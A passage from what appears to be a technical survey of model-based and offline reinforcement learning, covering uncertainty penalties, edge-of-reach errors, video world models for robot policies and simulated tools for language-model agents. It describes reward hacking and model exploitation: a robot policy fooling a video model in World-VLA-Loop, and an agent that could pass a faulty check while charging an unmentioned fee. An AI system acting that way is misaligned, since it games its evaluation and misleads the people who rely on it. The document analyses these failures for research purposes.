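Optimism is reasonable when a failed attempt takes little time and does little damage. On a physical robot, every round of data collection takes time and may break something, and the policy being tested may exploit a flaw in the model. Retraining also can't fix a model whose design can't represent the environment's true dynamics, as with the moving bullseyes in Talvitie's Shooter game.

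### Penalties when no new data can be had

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. Hospitals and car makers, for example, may have a lot of data but can't let a half-trained policy experiment on patients or in traffic. If a policy exploits an error in the model, nothing reveals the mistake before deployment. Most methods therefore discourage the policy from relying on uncertain predictions.

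Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training program fits an ensemble to the recordings once. It then trains the policy on short rollouts, as MBPO does, but with r̃ as the reward.

Suppose the recordings contain many gentle pushes of the mug and few hard ones. Five networks each predict where a push would leave the mug, and u is the standard deviation of their predictions. With λ = 0.1 per centimetre, the penalty reverses the choice between the two pushes.

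| Action | Predicted positions (cm) | Reward | u | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 49, 50, 50, 50, 51 | 0.70 | 0.6 cm | 0.64 |
| Hard push | 52, 58, 60, 62, 68 | 0.90 | 5.2 cm | 0.38 |

If λ is below about 0.044 per centimetre, the hard push still has the higher score. Engineers can't find the right λ by testing several policies on the real task, because offline learning rules out such tests.

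Yu and colleagues proved a lower bound on the real return of a policy trained with a large enough penalty. Their proof uses the version of the simulation lemma that averages errors over the model's own rollouts. Let V(s′) be the policy's real return from state s′, and let G(s, a) be the average of V over the model's next states minus its average over the real ones. The real return then equals the discounted sum of r − γG along the model's rollouts. If the penalty λu is at least γ|G| for every state and action, the penalised return can't exceed the real return. The policy with the highest penalised return therefore has a real return at least as high as any other policy's real return minus twice that other policy's total penalty. This lets the policy leave the recordings where the gain outweighs the risk.

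The condition is demanding. If u measures total variation distance and rewards are at most 1, the proof requires λ = γ/(1−γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99. Misplacing 1% of the probability then lowers the reward by 0.99 per step, almost all of it. The proof also assumes that u never underestimates the true error, and nobody can compute such a u without knowing the real transition probabilities.

In practice, u is a heuristic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives disagreement within the ensemble as the usual choice. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original MOPO experiments tried only the largest randomness predicted by any network. That measure penalises a fair coin toss even when every network predicts the odds correctly.

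*MOReL* (2020) uses a hard limit instead of a gradual penalty. It classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown according to the model's estimated accuracy. When the policy reaches an unknown pair, it receives a reward of −κ and moves to HALT, a state it can't leave. R-MAX does nearly the reverse, encouraging the policy to try whatever it hasn't tried.

The hard limit can block a short risky stretch that leads to a high reward. Suppose a route crosses three doubtful states, each with a penalty of 0.5, and then earns 5, while a safe route earns 3. MOPO's policy takes the doubtful route, which is worth 3.5 after penalties. MOReL ends that route at the first doubtful state, so its policy takes the safe one, which is the better choice if the penalties underestimate the danger. Both methods assume that the reward function is known, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*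 (2023) notes, so their original guarantees don't cover errors in a learned reward.

### When all the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement detects an error only if the networks make different mistakes. Suppose the recordings contain many hard pushes, but always with an empty mug, and the model's state doesn't include how full the mug is. The five networks predict 59, 60, 60, 60 and 61 centimetres for a hard push. These predictions have a standard deviation of 0.6 centimetres, so the penalised reward is 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the gentle push. The policy therefore pushes hard, but a full mug tips over and the reward is zero.

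Adding more networks wouldn't help, since they would train on the same recordings. More recordings of empty mugs wouldn't help either, because they would bring the predictions even closer together. MOReL would fail in the same way because it would classify the hard push as known. The networks can also share an error because they have the same design, for example when none of them can represent two separate outcomes.

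### Failure with a perfect model

The usual explanation for why these penalties work is that they stop the policy from exploiting the model where data are scarce. If that were the whole explanation, a perfect model would need no penalty. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of training unchanged.

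The experiments used simulated robots from D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks on which a score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" recordings come from that policy's training history, and "medium-expert" recordings combine the medium ones with an expert's runs. RAVL is Sims and colleagues' new method, and MOBILE was the strongest earlier method that penalised model uncertainty.

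| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
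| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average fell from 97 to 39. Sims and colleagues describe this as complete failure, which fits five of the nine rows, but two of the HalfCheetah scores hardly changed. The true dynamics have no model uncertainty, so every penalty based on that uncertainty becomes zero and the methods that use one become the same algorithm. The second column therefore also applies to methods that use the other penalties.

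The cause lies in the way Q is trained. After a simulated step from s to s′ with reward r, the training program moves Q towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Because the target includes Q's own estimate for the next state, that estimate has to be reasonable. Suppose the recordings contain mug positions up to 10 centimetres along a shelf, and each step moves the mug by at most 1 centimetre. A three-step rollout can reach a position between 12 and 13 centimetres only on its last step. The program uses Q at that position to compute targets but never updates Q there, because no rollout takes an action from that position. Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states.

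If Q's untrained estimate at 12.5 centimetres is 50 and the real return from there is 10, the estimate for the step before it is also about 40 too high. Further updates carry the error back through earlier steps. The policy learns to choose actions with high estimates, so it heads for the edge, where nothing corrects the estimates. In the Walker2d experiment, the estimates grew exponentially. Exploited rewards could explain this growth only if the model produced rewards of around 100 million, but its rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones.

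Sims and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a simple environment where an agent moves a point around a plane. They trained the agent on the true dynamics, using 10-step rollouts even though an episode lasted 30 steps. The agent improved at first, then began to aim for the edge-of-reach states, and finally ignored the reward. Correcting the Q-values only at those states solved the problem, even though they made up 0.4% of the states used in training.

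RAVL applies the same correction without knowing the true values. It trains several Q networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. The networks tend to disagree at states where none of them has been trained, so the lowest estimate there is usually much less inflated. RAVL has no penalty for model uncertainty, yet it averages 94 with the learned models and 96 with the true dynamics.

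A penalty for model uncertainty can therefore work for a reason unrelated to model errors, which are the usual explanation. Uncertainty is higher far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so the penalty applies to those states too. The collapse with a perfect model shows that the penalties were having this effect, and RAVL's success with learned models suggests that it was their main benefit on these tasks. Improving an existing system's model could then make its policy worse, because the penalty would shrink while the edge-of-reach states remained.

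The finding doesn't show that model errors are harmless. Sims and colleagues say that the learned models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, and that both problems could occur together elsewhere. Their explanation also applies only to methods that combine short rollouts with a learned Q-function. Ha and Schmidhuber's Take Cover controller had no Q-network and trained on whole games, so the vanishing fireballs were a real case of model exploitation. The original MBPO is probably less vulnerable than the offline methods, because its agent can visit an edge state in the real environment, and new rollouts can then start from that state.

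The same study compares the methods that use learned models on twelve D4RL datasets, the nine above and three of random behaviour. The average scores are 80 for MOBILE, 77 for RAVL and 70 for MOPO. EDAC, the model-free counterpart of RAVL, averages 76, and imitating the recordings gives 36. MOPO was ahead of earlier methods in 2020, but by 2024 a model-free method had overtaken it. Its penalty is still in use, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with PPO to train policies for real robots from fixed recordings.

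### Models trained only to preserve values

In the formula of Yu and colleagues, a prediction error matters only through G, the error in the average value of the next state. A model could therefore get the pattern on the mug completely wrong and still predict every return correctly. This suggests training a model only on what affects returns. Researchers call a model value equivalent to the world, for a given set of value functions V, if it predicts the right rewards and satisfies

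Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every state, action and V in the set. The sums run over all possible next states. Suppose a push leads with equal probability to a state worth 8 or a state worth 2. A model that always predicts a third state worth 5 passes the test, although that state never follows the push.

MuZero is the best-known system built on a similar idea. Zidan and colleagues write that its model predicts only the quantities relevant to planning. The network therefore does not have to reproduce every detail of an image, and most of those details have no effect on the score.

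This equivalence can fail when the policy changes, because V depends on the policy. When the policy improves, the values of the two real states may rise to 9 and 7 while the invented state is still worth 5 in the model, so the model undervalues the push. Jiang's two-state counterexample has this structure, because his false model is right about the random policy that collected the data but wrong about the best one. Requiring equivalence for more policies removes such errors, but the model must then represent more of the world.

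Training a model on values alone also gives up the supervision that comes from predicting observations. Janner and colleagues point out that such methods may therefore need at least as much data as model-free methods. As a compromise, TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards, returns and its own internal code for the next observation, but doesn't reconstruct the observation. This gives the model something to learn from every step, even when the reward is zero. Its predicted returns can still be wrong, however. A 2026 study found that TD-MPC2 overestimates values, which is partly why Spieler and Behnke added their uncertainty penalty.

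### Repair from human preferences

People can often recognise an impossible event even when nobody can collect new recordings. RENEW, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues released in July 2026, uses comparisons of predicted rollouts to correct the model itself. For a segment σ, it adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to each step:

ℓ(σ) = Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

It then treats the probability that a person finds σ₁ more realistic than σ₂ as

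1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₂) − ℓ(σ₁)))

and adjusts the model so that the answers people actually gave become more probable. The experiments used segments of a single step, for which the formula reduces to p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.3 to stopping at it. The predicted chance that a person prefers the stop is 0.3/0.9, or one third. An answer in favour of stopping makes training raise the second probability relative to the first.

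A comparison carries little information because it only ranks two outcomes, whereas a recorded step shows the right one. Models trained only on comparisons needed around a million to reach errors comparable to those from 1,000 recorded steps. RENEW needs fewer comparisons because it starts from an existing model and asks mostly about places where an ensemble's predictions disagree. On a small sliding-tile puzzle, 100,000 comparisons reduced RENEW's prediction error from 1.32 to 0.21, against 0.42 when the starting places were chosen evenly. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while evenly chosen questions made it worse, apparently by overwriting correct predictions.

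RENEW's advantage was smaller in larger mazes. In 20-by-20 mazes, it reached 94.9% accuracy with 1,600 comparisons, compared with 93.2% for evenly chosen questions. A program answered the questions instead of people, so the results don't show how the method copes with human mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues intend it for obvious violations, such as objects that pass through walls, and not for subtle physics. RENEW chooses its questions based on disagreement between the networks in its ensemble, so it is less likely to ask about an error they all share.

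## Training and testing robot policies in video world models

Several groups have used world models that generate video to train and test vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the drawer", into motor commands. It usually begins by imitating human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning in a video model lets it practise further without the robot, but it can then learn from generated events that would not happen in reality.

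### From a camera frame to a policy update

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, use a typical version of the method. Training repeats five steps:

1. The program loads one camera frame and an instruction.
2. The VLA chooses the next five actions.
3. A video model called WorldGym generates the frames that follow from these actions. The VLA receives them and chooses again, for up to 40 steps.
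4. GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that can answer questions about images), looks at every third frame. It gives the rollout a reward of 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't.
5. The program compares eight rollouts that began from the same frame and makes the actions in the successful ones more likely.

False feedback can enter at step 3, where the video may show a drawer closing when the real drawer would have stayed open, or at step 4, where the judge may pass a rollout even though its frames show a failure. In both cases the VLA receives a reward of 1, and nothing in the training loop detects the mistake.

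The instructions to GPT-4o warn that a model generated the video and that it may contain artifacts. This warning should stop the judge from failing a good rollout because of a blurry image, but it could also lead the judge to excuse an object that jumps into the gripper.

Step 5 uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives each rollout an advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours its actions:

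advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1.62 and each failure −0.54. If all eight have the same reward, the program discards the group because there is nothing to compare.

This makes a false success most harmful when real successes are rare. Suppose all eight rollouts fail but the judge passes one of them. The program should discard the group, but instead it gives the false success an advantage of +2.47, more than either real success received in the previous example.

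### Four tasks on a real robot

Sharma and colleagues started from the VLA OpenVLA-OFT, which had learned by imitating recordings of the WidowX robot arm. They trained it in WorldGym on 17 tasks, such as putting an eggplant into a pot, and tested it on a real WidowX with four other tasks. They ran the tests on AutoEval, a public robot station that resets the scene after each attempt, and repeated each ten-trial test five times.

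They also trained the same starting policy in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator that copies this robot and its surroundings. The table gives success rates on the real robot, with standard errors.

| Task | Imitation only | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in WorldGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4 ± 4% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
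| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 ± 4% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

The two eggplant tasks provide the strongest evidence, since their gains are far too large to be due to chance. Training in WorldGym made no difference to closing the drawer. SIMPLER's 12-point lead on that task and WorldGym's 18-point gain over imitation on opening the drawer could both be due to chance. Some of the standard errors also look too small. The ±2 in the last row means that the five blocks of ten trials happened to have almost identical scores. For 50 independent trials, a success rate of 78% has a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 87%.

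The comparison with SIMPLER isn't a clean test of the two stand-ins, because the rewards differed. The starting policy rarely completed any task in SIMPLER except closing the drawer, so most groups of rollouts would have earned only zero rewards. The researchers therefore added partial rewards of 0.1 for conditions such as grasping or lifting the object, and summed them over all the steps. A policy can collect these rewards by holding the eggplant in the air, which may have taught it the wrong behaviour. SIMPLER also had an advantage, because its training tasks included copies of the four test tasks. The starting policy's low scores in SIMPLER weren't necessarily simulator errors, because it also failed the real eggplant tasks more than 90% of the time.

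Sharma and colleagues also used the same video model without reinforcement learning. They generated an equal number of steps in WorldGym, kept the rollouts that the judge passed, and trained the VLA to imitate them along with the original demonstrations. Its success rates on the four tasks, in the order of the table, were 30%, 60%, 10% and 17%, hardly better than before. (A rate of 17% can't come from 50 trials, so this policy was probably tested in fewer.) Sharma and colleagues suggest that imitation is more vulnerable to hallucinated frames and wrong verdicts. It copies every false success as if it were a demonstration and learns nothing from the failures.

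Training can also begin from a frame of the test scene. This raised the success rate for closing the drawer from 62% to 100%, but the policy generally got worse at the other tasks.

Other variants trained with distracting objects in the starting images, with new instructions, or on more tasks. They scored between 78% and 81%, compared with 74% for the ordinary version and 58% for imitation. These scores come from WorldGym, where the policies trained, so they are weaker evidence than the trials on the robot.

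### Retraining the model on the policy's own attempts

The usual remedy for a video model's bias towards success is to retrain it on the policy's real attempts, including the failures.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues did this in *WMPO* (2025) before training a VLA with GRPO in the video model. While training the video model, they also added noise to its input frames so that it learned to continue from imperfect images. Talvitie's self-correcting models were trained on their own faulty predictions for the same purpose.

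Most of the tests used a physics simulator in place of the real world. The table gives average success over four tasks, with 128 starting positions per task. Each method could use the same number of attempts in the simulator. Direct GRPO trained the policy on these attempts without a video model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer the actions in successful attempts to those in failed ones.

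| Attempts available | Starting policy | Direct GRPO | DPO | GRPO in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 33.6% | 33.2% | 37.3% | 47.1% |
| 1,280 | 33.6% | 37.1% | 42.4% | 57.6% |

The video model helped because the policy could practise many times from each recorded starting position. The policy also learned to recover from mistakes. When a square part hit the peg it was supposed to fit over, the trained policy lifted the part and realigned it, whereas the starting policy kept pushing. In the same task on a real robot, with a clearance of 5 millimetres, the starting policy succeeded in 53% of 30 trials, DPO in 60% and the policy trained in the video model in 70%. The policy trained in the video model had only five more successes than the starting policy, so the difference could be chance.

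In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how retraining a video model changes the outcomes it predicts. They took the actions from 50 short recordings of a real robot touching objects (30 successes and 20 failures) and replayed them in two versions of the model.

| Data used to adapt the model | Real successes shown as successes | Real failures shown as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
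| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

The first version showed more than half of the real failures as successes. The second made this mistake once but missed two more of the real successes.

Guo and colleagues also had to correct the judge, a smaller vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-4B. On 40 rollouts labelled by people, it passed 8 of the 18 failures when prompted for a simple yes or no. They therefore accepted a rollout only if its probability of "yes" was above 0.8, which greatly reduced the false passes. A strict threshold also rejects some real successes, but the program can generate more rollouts to replace them.

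In each of the full method's two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts at each of five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, scooping nuts and drawing a circle. The researchers retrained the video model on these attempts and used it to generate 500 rollouts per kind of task. They then trained the VLA to imitate the real successes and the generated rollouts that the judge passed.

Average success on the robot rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Imitating only the real successes, with the same number of real attempts, gave 75.2%. The real attempts could therefore account for 29 of the 41 points gained, and the generated rollouts added about 12. Each of these averages covers 250 trials, so those 12 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The generated data helped most with drawing a circle, the hardest task, raising success from 56% to 78%.

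VLAW and the unsuccessful imitation experiment in World-Gymnast both trained policies to imitate successful attempts generated by a video model. But VLAW first retrained the video model and the judge on real failures. This suggests that World-Gymnast's poor result was due at least partly to errors in its video model and judge, not just to imitation. The two studies used different robots, tasks and starting policies, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

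### A policy that fooled the model

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on near misses, such as a gripper closing just beside a cup. These look almost the same as successes until the last moment, so a video model has to represent small differences in position to distinguish them. The researchers recorded about 50 successes and 50 near misses for each task and used them to adapt a video model.

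They also replaced the outside judge with a small network that predicts the reward from the video model's internal code. Training minimises the loss

L = L_video + λ Σ(r̂ − r)²

where r̂ is the predicted reward, r is the recorded one and λ sets the weight of the second term. The internal code must therefore distinguish success from failure, which should also make the generated frames more accurate. To test this, Liu and colleagues checked how often the generated video showed the correct outcome on two simulated tasks and one real one.

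| Version of the model | Simulated task 1 | Simulated task 2 | Real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| No reward prediction | 68% | 70% | 80% |
| No near misses in the data | 60% | 66% | 54% |

They then trained a VLA in the model for two real-world tasks, placing a cup on a plate and pushing a cube into a dustpan. After the first round, they added the new policy's real-world attempts to the data and retrained the video model. The second round started again from the original VLA, so a higher score in that round can't be due to training the same policy for longer.

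| Task, 30 trials each | Original VLA | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the cup | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push the cube | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

In the first round, the policy learned to move in front of the cube. The video model wrongly predicted the result of this movement, so the policy earned rewards for behaviour that worked poorly on the robot. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. It is also model exploitation, because the error was in the predicted movement. After they added recordings of these attempts to the training data, the model handled such cases better and the next policy pushed more precisely.

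On the real robot, the success rate at pushing the cube rose from 26.7% to 40.0% in the same round that the policy learned this trick, so improvement on the robot doesn't prove that a policy is free of exploits. Liu and colleagues show the trick in example videos but don't report how often it occurred. The gains from the second round are also uncertain, since they amount to four more successes in 30 trials on each task.

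This model's video becomes badly blurred after about 300 frames, so the researchers left out a set of simulated tasks that usually take 300 to 400 frames.

### Why a poor judge can still be useful

Liu and colleagues compared their built-in reward with an outside judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. On one simulated task, the built-in reward was correct on 90% of the rollouts and the outside judge on only 58%. A VLA trained with an outside judge from the same model family still improved on that task, from 73.9% to 88.0%. With the built-in reward, it reached 91.9%.

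A simple formula helps to explain this. Let p be the policy's real success rate. Let t be the share of real successes that the model and judge together count as successes, and f the share of real failures that they count as successes. Then

judged success rate = f + (t − f) × p

Suppose a real success is judged a success with probability t = 0.8, and a failure is judged a success with probability f = 0.5. If training raises the real success rate from 40% to 60%, the judged rate rises from 62% to 68%. The reward still favours the better policy, but the measured improvement is 6 percentage points instead of 20. These errors make training slower and noisier, but they don't change its direction as long as t is larger than f and both stay the same.

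The rate f can depend on what the policy does. Suppose that when the gripper moves in front of the cube, the model and judge count 95% of the failures as successes. A policy that always makes this movement and always fails would then have a judged success rate of 95%, higher than the 80% for a policy that always succeeds in the normal way. A few errors concentrated on one movement can therefore do more harm than many errors spread evenly over all movements.

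This is also a reason for caution about the judge in WMPO, a network trained to recognise success in eight-frame clips. It passes a rollout if any clip scores above a threshold. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false passes and missed successes, was above 0.95 on every simulated task. But longer rollouts contain more clips, which gives more chances for a false pass. If 200 clips each had an independent 0.1% chance of passing by mistake, 18% of failed rollouts would pass. The real figure would be lower because overlapping clips share many of their errors. However, training the policy against this judge favours movements that make such mistakes more common.

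### Testing policies in a video model

Testing uses the same method without the last step. To check the predicted success rates, engineers need real ones for at least some of the policies. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x is a policy's success rate in the model, y is its real success rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. If the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, r is 1. If there is no linear relation, r is 0.

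A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted success rates are correct, or that the model ranks the policies in the right order. Ranking errors need a separate measure, such as the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, engineers find the others that the model wrongly ranks above or below it, and record the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any of them. They then average these differences over all the policies. The following figures are invented.

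| | Real robot | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Policy B | 40% | 70% | 45% |
| Policy C | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Policy D | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Average error | – | 25 points | 11 points |
| Correlation r | – | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | – | 0 points | 10 points |

Model 1 overestimates every policy's success rate, but it ranks the policies correctly. Model 2's predictions are closer to the real rates, but an engineer who relied on them would choose policy C, whose real success rate is 20 points below the best policy's. Model 1 would be worse for deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use, because it predicts 60% success for a policy that succeeds 20% of the time.

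Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, improved the correlation by changing the code in which a video model makes its predictions. The network that produces this code usually learns only to rebuild single images, so nothing encourages it to make the next code easy to predict. Scardecchia and Yang added a second goal,

L = (1 − λ) L_rebuild + λ L_time

where L_time can, for example, measure how well a small network predicts the next code from the present code and the action. They kept the first goal because predictability alone would allow the code to leave out details that the judge needs. They also gave the network that turns codes back into images an earlier frame to work from, so the code didn't have to store everything in the scene.

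These changes raised the correlation between predicted and real success by up to 0.45 when a vision-language model judged the outcomes. They also reduced image errors by 15% to 24% on long videos and on scenes unlike the training data. But good images aren't enough for useful predictions. The 2025 benchmark *World-in-World* found that task success depends more on how well a model responds to actions than on how its video looks.

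### Why ranking is easier than training

The judged-success formula also shows why a flawed model can rank policies correctly. Guo and colleagues' first video model, adapted only to demonstrations, showed 93% of real successes and 55% of real failures as successes. Suppose these rates held for whole attempts and were the same for every policy. The model would then predict a success rate of 73% for their starting policy, which really succeeded 46% of the time, and 88% for their final policy, which succeeded 87% of the time. It would rank the two policies correctly but shrink the difference between them from 41 percentage points to 16. The retrained model would predict 43% and 76%.

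The assumption that the error rates are the same for every policy is more reasonable for testing than for training. Engineers usually test only a few policies, and if those policies were trained elsewhere, they have not learned to exploit this model's errors. Training inside the model selects for behaviour that benefits from its errors. A model that ranks existing policies perfectly may therefore still contain an error that ruins a new policy trained inside it.

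Liu and colleagues trained their real-world policies in a video model and plotted the policies' progress using success rates from that same model, but they measured the final results on the robot. A second video model would be a more independent test, unless it has the same errors as the first.

### Steering the model towards failures

Even with an accurate video model, engineers can miss a danger if they generate too few videos. Suppose a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from a height, and the beans spill in 5% of cases. Ten random videos would have a 60% chance of showing no spill. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by searching for a failure that is possible according to the model.

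Their method searches over the random noise from which the video model starts, because this noise determines which future the model shows for a given first frame and sequence of actions. An engineer describes the failure in words, such as "the coffee beans spill", and a vision-language model scores the generated video:

score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities it assigns to those answers when asked whether the video matches the description. The program changes the noise in the direction that raises this score, generates a new video and repeats the process, ten times for the robot tasks.

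Without a limit, the search can produce noise unlike anything the model received in training, and the video then shows impossible events. Seo and colleagues therefore penalise unusual noise. Their robot model starts from 57,600 random numbers, which together form a vector whose length is almost always close to √57,600, or 240. One penalty keeps the length near that value, and two others discourage patterns that random noise wouldn't contain.

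They first tested the method on a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed at random, so that they knew exactly which routes could end in a collision. The method found most of the possible collisions and raised few false alarms. Without the penalties, it also reported collisions on many safe routes.

The robot tests used 100 real attempts that had failed and replayed their actions in a video model. Random generation showed a failure in 54% of cases, and steered generation showed one in 94%. Since all 100 attempts were failures, these figures don't measure false alarms. Some examples suggest the steering had limits, as it produced a spill from an open bag of coffee beans but not from a closed one.

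Seo and colleagues then used the steered videos to weight demonstrations for training a VLA. They had 40 successful demonstrations per task, but some may have succeeded by luck. If steering could make a demonstration fail in the video model, they reduced its weight in training from 1 to 0.1. They report that the resulting policy succeeded on the robot 71% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy trained with equal weights. This is a cautious use of a world model, because the VLA still learns only from real actions. If the model wrongly predicts a failure, the policy loses most of the benefit of one good demonstration, but it doesn't learn an action that works only in the model.

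The method can't find failures that the video model can't generate. When Seo and colleagues used a driving model that had not been trained on collisions, steering couldn't make it generate one. Steering can also exploit the vision-language model, raising the score without meaningfully changing the video. The method is also slow, because current models take several minutes to generate each video and the search needs a new one after every change to the noise.

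## Language-model agents trained in simulated environments

A language-model agent acts by writing text, either a message to a person or a call to a tool, such as a function that searches for flights or edits a file. Training one on live systems is risky because it could place real orders on a shop's website or delete records that may be impossible to restore. Developers therefore use imitation websites, tools and users, and often have a second language model simulate some of them.

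The tools and the user determine what text the agent receives next, so together they form its transition model. The position paper *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) argues on these grounds that developers should adopt the framework roboticists use for transfer from simulation.

### One training step

Suppose an agent has to move a customer's flight from Friday to Saturday. A typical training step runs as follows:

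1. The training program loads an imitation airline's database and gives the simulated user private instructions, including the new date and a limit on extra costs.
2. The simulated user writes an opening message.
3. The agent replies or calls a tool, and the simulated user or tool responds. This repeats until the conversation ends.
4. A check gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It may compare the final database with the expected one, or ask a language model for a verdict.
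5. The program compares several attempts at the same task and updates the agent, often with GRPO.

At step 3, a simulated tool can give false feedback. The language model playing the airline's tool might reply that it changed a cheap ticket when the real tool would have refused. The agent then learns to ignore fare rules. The simulated user can also be too helpful. If it gives the booking number, the date and the cost limit in its first message, the agent never learns to ask for them. At step 4, the check may find the Saturday flight in the database and pass the attempt, even though the agent charged the customer a fee without mentioning it. Relying on the wrong tool reply or the helpful user is model exploitation, and satisfying a faulty check is reward hacking.

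### How well language models imitate tools

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 400 recorded tool calls from 167 small software environments. Each model received the full state before the call, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. The correct answers came from running the code. The table gives the results for one model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

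| Changes made by the call | Reply correct | New state correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

With three to six changes, the reply was usually right, but the new state was almost always wrong. An agent would read that its booking had changed and would see no sign of the error until a later call or the final check used the faulty record.

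These figures probably overstate how often a simulated tool would mislead an agent. One wrong field makes the whole state count as wrong, and some fields depend on information the state may not contain, such as the clock time. The models also answered without extended reasoning. A much smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained to predict the state did so better than all seven.

Simulated tools can also get error messages wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with 50 recorded uses of the workplace app Lark, half of which had failed. A baseline simulator produced generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes. An agent trained on the generic messages gets no practice at reading those codes. Simulated tools written as program code came much closer to the real replies.

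### Training on generated replies

Agents can still learn from a simulator's imperfect replies. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents Simia, a method in which the language model o4-mini simulates the tools' replies and judges success, without access to the real database. In one example, it made up an email address and a date of birth in response to a call for a customer's details.

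They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate generated recordings of office tasks, then trained it further with GRPO on tasks that use one application. They tested it on tasks that use two or three applications, running in the OfficeBench benchmark's original software.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then GRPO in the original software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
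| Then GRPO with simulated tools | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The published percentages fit test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so the last two rows differ by only two or three tasks each. This is better evidence that simulated tools can match the original software than that they surpass it. Li and colleagues suggest that the advantage came from the simulator's error messages. When a calendar entry failed, the original software printed a fixed error message, while the simulator returned a message that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The original software would never give this hint, but the hint may have helped the agent find actions that also work without it.

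Most of Simia's improvement came before reinforcement learning. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, imitation raised the same model's average from 14.7% to 40.1%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO then added less than three points. The small model imitated recordings from o4-mini and GPT-5, which are much stronger, so some of the gain comes from copying better models. The users in τ²-Bench are also simulated.

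Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained a separate language model to simulate the environment. Their system, DreamGym, learns from recorded steps, each with a written explanation of why the action led to the next state. It predicts a new state by retrieving similar past steps and reasoning about the action's effect. It also takes tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, and generates harder variants of them.

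The tasks were shopping on a website (WebShop), doing household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and using copies of several kinds of website (WebArena). The table shows published success rates averaged over three language models. Every row except the first is also averaged over two learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO.

| Training | Real steps used by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
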